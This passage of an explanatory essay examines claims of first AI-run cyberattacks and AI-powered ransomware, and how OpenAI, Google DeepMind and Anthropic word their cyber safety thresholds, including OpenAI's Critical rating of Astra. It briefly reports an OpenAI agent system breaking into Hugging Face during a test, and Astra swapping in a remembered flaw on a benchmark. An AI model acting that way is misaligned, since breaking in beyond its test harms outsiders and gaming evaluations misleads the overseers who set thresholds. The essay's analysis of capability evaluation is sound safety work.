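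Critics generally questioned whether this case counted as "documented" rather than offering an earlier one. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the account "marketing guff" while agreeing that AI is a great help. Anthropic did not answer the journalists' requests for technical details, according to the report. Whether an account that outsiders can't check counts as a "documented case" depends on who must have access to the documentation.

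Others accepted the facts but doubted their importance. One critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* thought that such methods probably lower an attacker's labour costs without fundamentally changing cyberattacks. Anthropic's report partly supports this view, describing the hackers' own programming as "integration rather than novel capabilities". By the first table's definitions, at most the technique for running the operation was new.

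Headlines left out the qualifiers. Fox Business ran *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, and the AI Incident Database lists another headline announcing the "World's First Autonomous AI Hack". If "autonomous" means that nobody operates the program during the attack, the Fox Business headline is wrong, because the Morris worm spread across the early internet by itself in 1988. Anthropic corrected the request speed in its summary but left the claims to a first unchanged.

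A year later, Otto reported that Google's analysts believed exploit_agent was the first cyberattack that AI had run from end to end. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that four months earlier, in July 2026, Hugging Face had described the break-in by OpenAI's models as "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". If both descriptions are right, Google's case was not the first overall, but it could still be the first by "threat actors", the narrower wording that Otto quotes from Google. The term means people who attack others deliberately, whereas OpenAI was running a test that went wrong.

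### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. When it runs, the program sends prewritten prompts to a freely available OpenAI model, which writes small scripts to search the victim's files, copy them and encrypt them. ESET's researchers found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

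The researchers had good evidence that PromptLock was "AI-powered", because they had the program and could see the prompts in it. They had no evidence of an attack. The announcement called PromptLock a proof of concept, though only below the headline, and the ESET research post added that a function for destroying files seemed unfinished.

Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University's engineering school built PromptLock, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. ESET learned two days after its announcement that the program was "not actual malware", according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program won't function outside a laboratory.

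ESET updated its research post on 3 September to acknowledge the academic prototype, which it said supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. But it still said that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine also amended its article to explain where the program came from.

ESET was right that it had never claimed an attack took place. The rest of its claim depends on whether "ransomware" describes what a program can do or what somebody uses it for. A prototype that encrypts files and writes a ransom note is ransomware under the first definition, but not under the second if it is used only for a demonstration. The university was inconsistent on this point, since one of its headlines calls the prototype the first AI-powered ransomware and its other article denies that it was real malware. If PromptLock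 was a first, Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) sensibly divides the credit between the university for building it and ESET for noticing it first.

"AI-powered" can also mean either that ransomware uses a model during the attack, as PromptLock does, or that it was written with a model's help. The Infosecurity Magazine article also describes a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware, which needed no model once they were finished. Under the second meaning, that criminal's ransomware, which was meant for real victims, could be called the first instead. ESET's claim would have caused much less alarm, and needed no later update, if its headline had called PromptLock the first known prototype of ransomware that queries a language model as it runs.

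### The exploit that attackers developed with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group gave the details behind the company's announcement that it had "for the first time" caught attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The attackers were criminals targeting a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's makers, who fixed the flaw.

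Google based its belief on the style of the exploit, a Python script. The script contained many explanatory notes like those in a tutorial, detailed help menus, tidy textbook formatting and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used an AI model, though it did not think the model was its own.

The invented score is the most persuasive of these clues. A criminal has little reason to put a severity score in an exploit, let alone make one up, whereas models often add false details that look official. But the clues only bear on who wrote the script. If a person had found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit, the script would look the same.

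The report goes further and states that AI supported both the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. It also cites the kind of flaw as evidence. The tool's programmer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the two-factor check. Fuzzers rarely notice such mistakes because nothing crashes, while language models are good at spotting code that conflicts with its author's apparent intention. This is a good example of a finding that "pattern matching" describes poorly, but the kind of flaw isn't strong evidence of who found it, because human auditors also find such contradictions by reading code.

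Google's own position on that question seems to have been less firm than the report's. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, the analysts had not yet determined whether AI had also discovered the flaw. The headline of Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026) nevertheless stated that hackers had used AI to identify it. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary by one of Google's analysts, more cautiously described an exploit developed "with the assistance of AI".

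The meaning of "first" changed in a similar way. Google claimed only that it had not itself identified such a case before. CyberScoop reported that this probably wasn't the first time attackers had built a zero-day exploit with AI, and Google's John Hultquist called it "probably the tip of the iceberg". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) described it as the first confirmed case of its kind.

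GTG-1002 may be an earlier case, since Claude wrote its own exploit for a flaw in one target's systems. Anthropic does not call the flaw a zero-day or identify the software. If the people responsible for the software didn't know about the flaw, it was a zero-day under most established definitions, and the espionage campaign preceded the criminals Google reported by about eight months. Google's statement about what it had itself identified would still be true, but SiliconANGLE's version would be doubtful.

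Practitioners had fewer complaints about this claim than about Anthropic's. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* called the framing "technically correct" and the flaw a real find. Its author thought the attackers had failed at the next stage, by trusting a script that still looked like a tutorial. SiliconANGLE also reported that the attackers' mistakes had probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

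DIGIT quoted the key sentence of Google's report as saying that the attackers had "likely" used an AI model, but a later copy of the report lacks the word "likely". Google may have removed the word after publication, or DIGIT may have misquoted the sentence. Google does not appear to have announced any correction.

Attackers can easily remove the evidence that any later claim of this kind would depend on. Google's analysts recognised the script as a model's work from the notes and the false score, which nobody had deleted. An attacker who used AI a year earlier and removed such traces would probably not have appeared in any report.

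## The same words in company safety thresholds

Some AI companies also use "zero-day" and "novel" in their safety policies. A disputed word can matter more there than in a press release, because its meaning can decide whether a company may keep developing a model. These policies also served as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

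### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model is Critical if it has either of two abilities, both of which involve "hardened" systems, which have extra defences that make flaws hard to exploit.

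One ability is developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". The other is carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the model is given only a broad goal.

OpenAI doesn't define "zero-day", "human intervention" or "novel" in these thresholds, and the document has no glossary. Its explanation of the Critical threshold gives "novel zero-days" as an example of what makes an operation novel, so a new flaw of an old type might be enough. But nearly every zero-day is new in that sense, so the extra "novel" is either redundant or sets a stricter requirement. A separate entry on autonomy describes attacks "without being directed by a human", which is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention" because someone who approves each step of an attack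 intervenes in it without necessarily directing it.

Paraphrases have changed the thresholds further. In a post about cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as including "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", although the framework's definition of High doesn't mention zero-days. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* omits the word "novel" when describing the ability to carry out whole attacks, so a familiar kind of attack would seem to qualify.

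Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't use "zero-day", "autonomous" or "novel". A model reaches its only cyber threshold if it helps attackers with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The framework calls this help "uplift", but its glossary defines neither "uplift" nor "severe". With this threshold, Google DeepMind avoids arguing about what a zero-day is but has to estimate how much harm a model would add, which may be harder.

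Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold, although the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The policy does have a threshold for "novel" chemical and biological weapons, which a model would meet if it let a well-resourced team manage without specialists whose skills perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. A threshold for hacking could use a similar comparison with human experts.

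In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because readers could take the old wording to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### One test result, several readings

Whether a model meets OpenAI's condition on exploits depends partly on the definition of "zero-day". The Illinois researchers' definition would include public flaws newer than the model's training data. Most established definitions would exclude these, but they differ on whether a flaw counts while the vendor is secretly fixing it. The definition behind Google's annual count would make the condition almost untestable, because a flaw qualifies only after attackers have used it.

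"Without human intervention" could mean that nobody contacted the system during the run, as in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, or only that nobody gave it technical help.

Suppose a company has an agent attack ten hardened programs, and the agent produces working exploits for eight of them. Three use flaws that became public and were patched after the model's training cutoff. Two use flaws that the vendors knew about but hadn't announced or fixed. The other three use flaws that nobody had reported.

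In four of the eight successful runs, an employee told the agent that its exploit had failed on the official version of the program and asked it to try again. One of these runs involved a public flaw, one a flaw known only to the vendor, and two an unreported flaw. The table shows how many of the eight exploits count under each reading.

| What "zero-day" requires | Staff may report a failure | Nobody may contact the agent |
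|---|---|---|
| flaw absent from the training data | 8 | 4 |
| flaw not yet public | 5 | 2 |
| flaw unknown to the vendor | 3 | 1 |

The model crosses the threshold under two of the six readings if "many" means at least half of the ten programs, and under four if it means three. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in the test and still disagree about whether the company must halt development.

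The condition on whole attacks similarly depends on what "novel" means. The Cairn campaign against universities was novel if an unreported flaw is enough, but not if the strategy itself must be new. The campaign would not be good evidence of a Critical model under either reading, because the medical imaging program the agents broke into hardly counts as a hardened target.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

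OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI still used the existing wording when it reached its decision on Astra two weeks later.

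On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The company explained this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", a looser phrase than "without human intervention". Crossing the threshold had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but OpenAI released the model on 3 September after judging that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough.

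OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evidence from ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model's memory had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead.

OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also came across two other flaws during this test, and these are the only ones OpenAI calls zero-days in its account of the test.

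Another test, Sandbox Bench, shows that researchers can sometimes build a benchmark from real zero-days. It has 22 challenges involving software like that in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra solved ten, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, and OpenAI withheld the names of the affected programs while it reported the flaws.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The agents had the programs' source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and up to 64 could work at once under the main agent. OpenAI's experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

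Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

The request to adapt the browser exploit was literally an intervention, but a minor one. The experts did not tell Astra how to get past the defences missing from its first target, and an attacker with no special skill could have made the same request. Disqualifying the result because of the request would be unreasonable. A stricter reader could still fairly say that Astra did not identify its first target as unrealistic by itself.

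"Many" and "hardened" are harder to settle. OpenAI describes successes against these two targets but doesn't say how many targets it tried in the expert-led tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, and found several zero-days in real products. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In one successful browser attack, testers had switched off the sandbox, a defence that limits the damage an exploit can do.

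These findings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. The two organisations tested different targets under different conditions, and OpenAI's threshold requires "hardened" systems, not "fully hardened" ones. OpenAI's decision was reasonable if success against a few very difficult targets is good evidence that the model could succeed against many. Someone who wanted to see many successes would need more results than OpenAI published.

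The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests similar abilities without deciding whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. One of its simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed this network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

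AISI describes the attacks in these tests as end-to-end and autonomous, but the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes an account of earlier tests in which the institute says it "explicitly directed" the model to attack. The attacks can still be called autonomous, but success on an undefended network can't show that a model meets OpenAI's condition on hardened targets. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a caution that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach specific capability thresholds.

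### Strict and loose definitions

The best argument for strict definitions is that they let outsiders check a company's decision. Vague wording can cause false alarms, which can halt expensive work, and after several of them people may ignore a real one. It can also help a company avoid an alarm. A company that is falling behind its competitors could decide that three programs aren't "many", or that one message from an employee means the model needed human intervention. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. If the wording is also vague, critics have little to hold the company to.

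Defenders of looser definitions can reply that a strict one may exclude a dangerous model on a technicality. In the invented test, the agent exploited eight hardened programs with, at most, an occasional request to try again, which a criminal could easily make. Customers are also no safer from a flaw just because the vendor has privately heard about it. Precise tests go out of date, too. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks.

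OpenAI kept its definition of Critical but lowered the evidence it needed before acting, from showing that Astra had crossed the threshold to being unable to rule it out. It therefore took precautions more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical, which is why its announcement of 7 August seems to support the looser approach. Google DeepMind's policy includes a similar precaution, "alert thresholds" set slightly earlier than the main ones.

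Companies can therefore define their terms strictly and still act early if their definitions match the danger, for example by allowing the model any help that an unskilled attacker could give it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds matter more than its others because, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

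### Six facts that make a claim checkable

Anthropic asks outside reviewers to judge whether its risk reports contain enough information to assess the risks. For a claim about AI hacking, that would include six facts. OpenAI supplied several of them for Astra.

1. Who knew of the flaw, and when. A claim should give the dates on which the vendor and the public learned of it. OpenAI describes the browser and operating-system flaws as previously unknown, but withholds the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched. Publishing the CVE numbers and reporting dates after the fixes would let outsiders check.

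2. What information the agent had. This includes the model's knowledge cutoff and any description of the flaw, source code, patch or web access. OpenAI lists these materials in enough detail to distinguish finding an unknown flaw from exploiting a known one.

3. What people did before, during and after the run. OpenAI's rule against expert hints is useful, and so is its admission that staff asked Astra to redo the browser exploit. Without that admission, readers might have assumed that the model reached the official release unprompted.

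4. How the researchers counted runs. They should report the number of targets, the attempts at each and the failures. OpenAI explains that its ExploitBench score combines five attempts per flaw, but gives no comparable figures for the expert-led tests.

5. What existing tools achieve on the same task. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows how much its models improved. A comparison with fuzzers or human specialists would show how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

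6. What earlier work the claim excludes. OpenAI called Astra the first model "we are designating at this level", which limits the claim to its own decisions. SecurityWeek dropped that limit from its headline, although OpenAI's designations can't show whether another company's model had the same abilities earlier.
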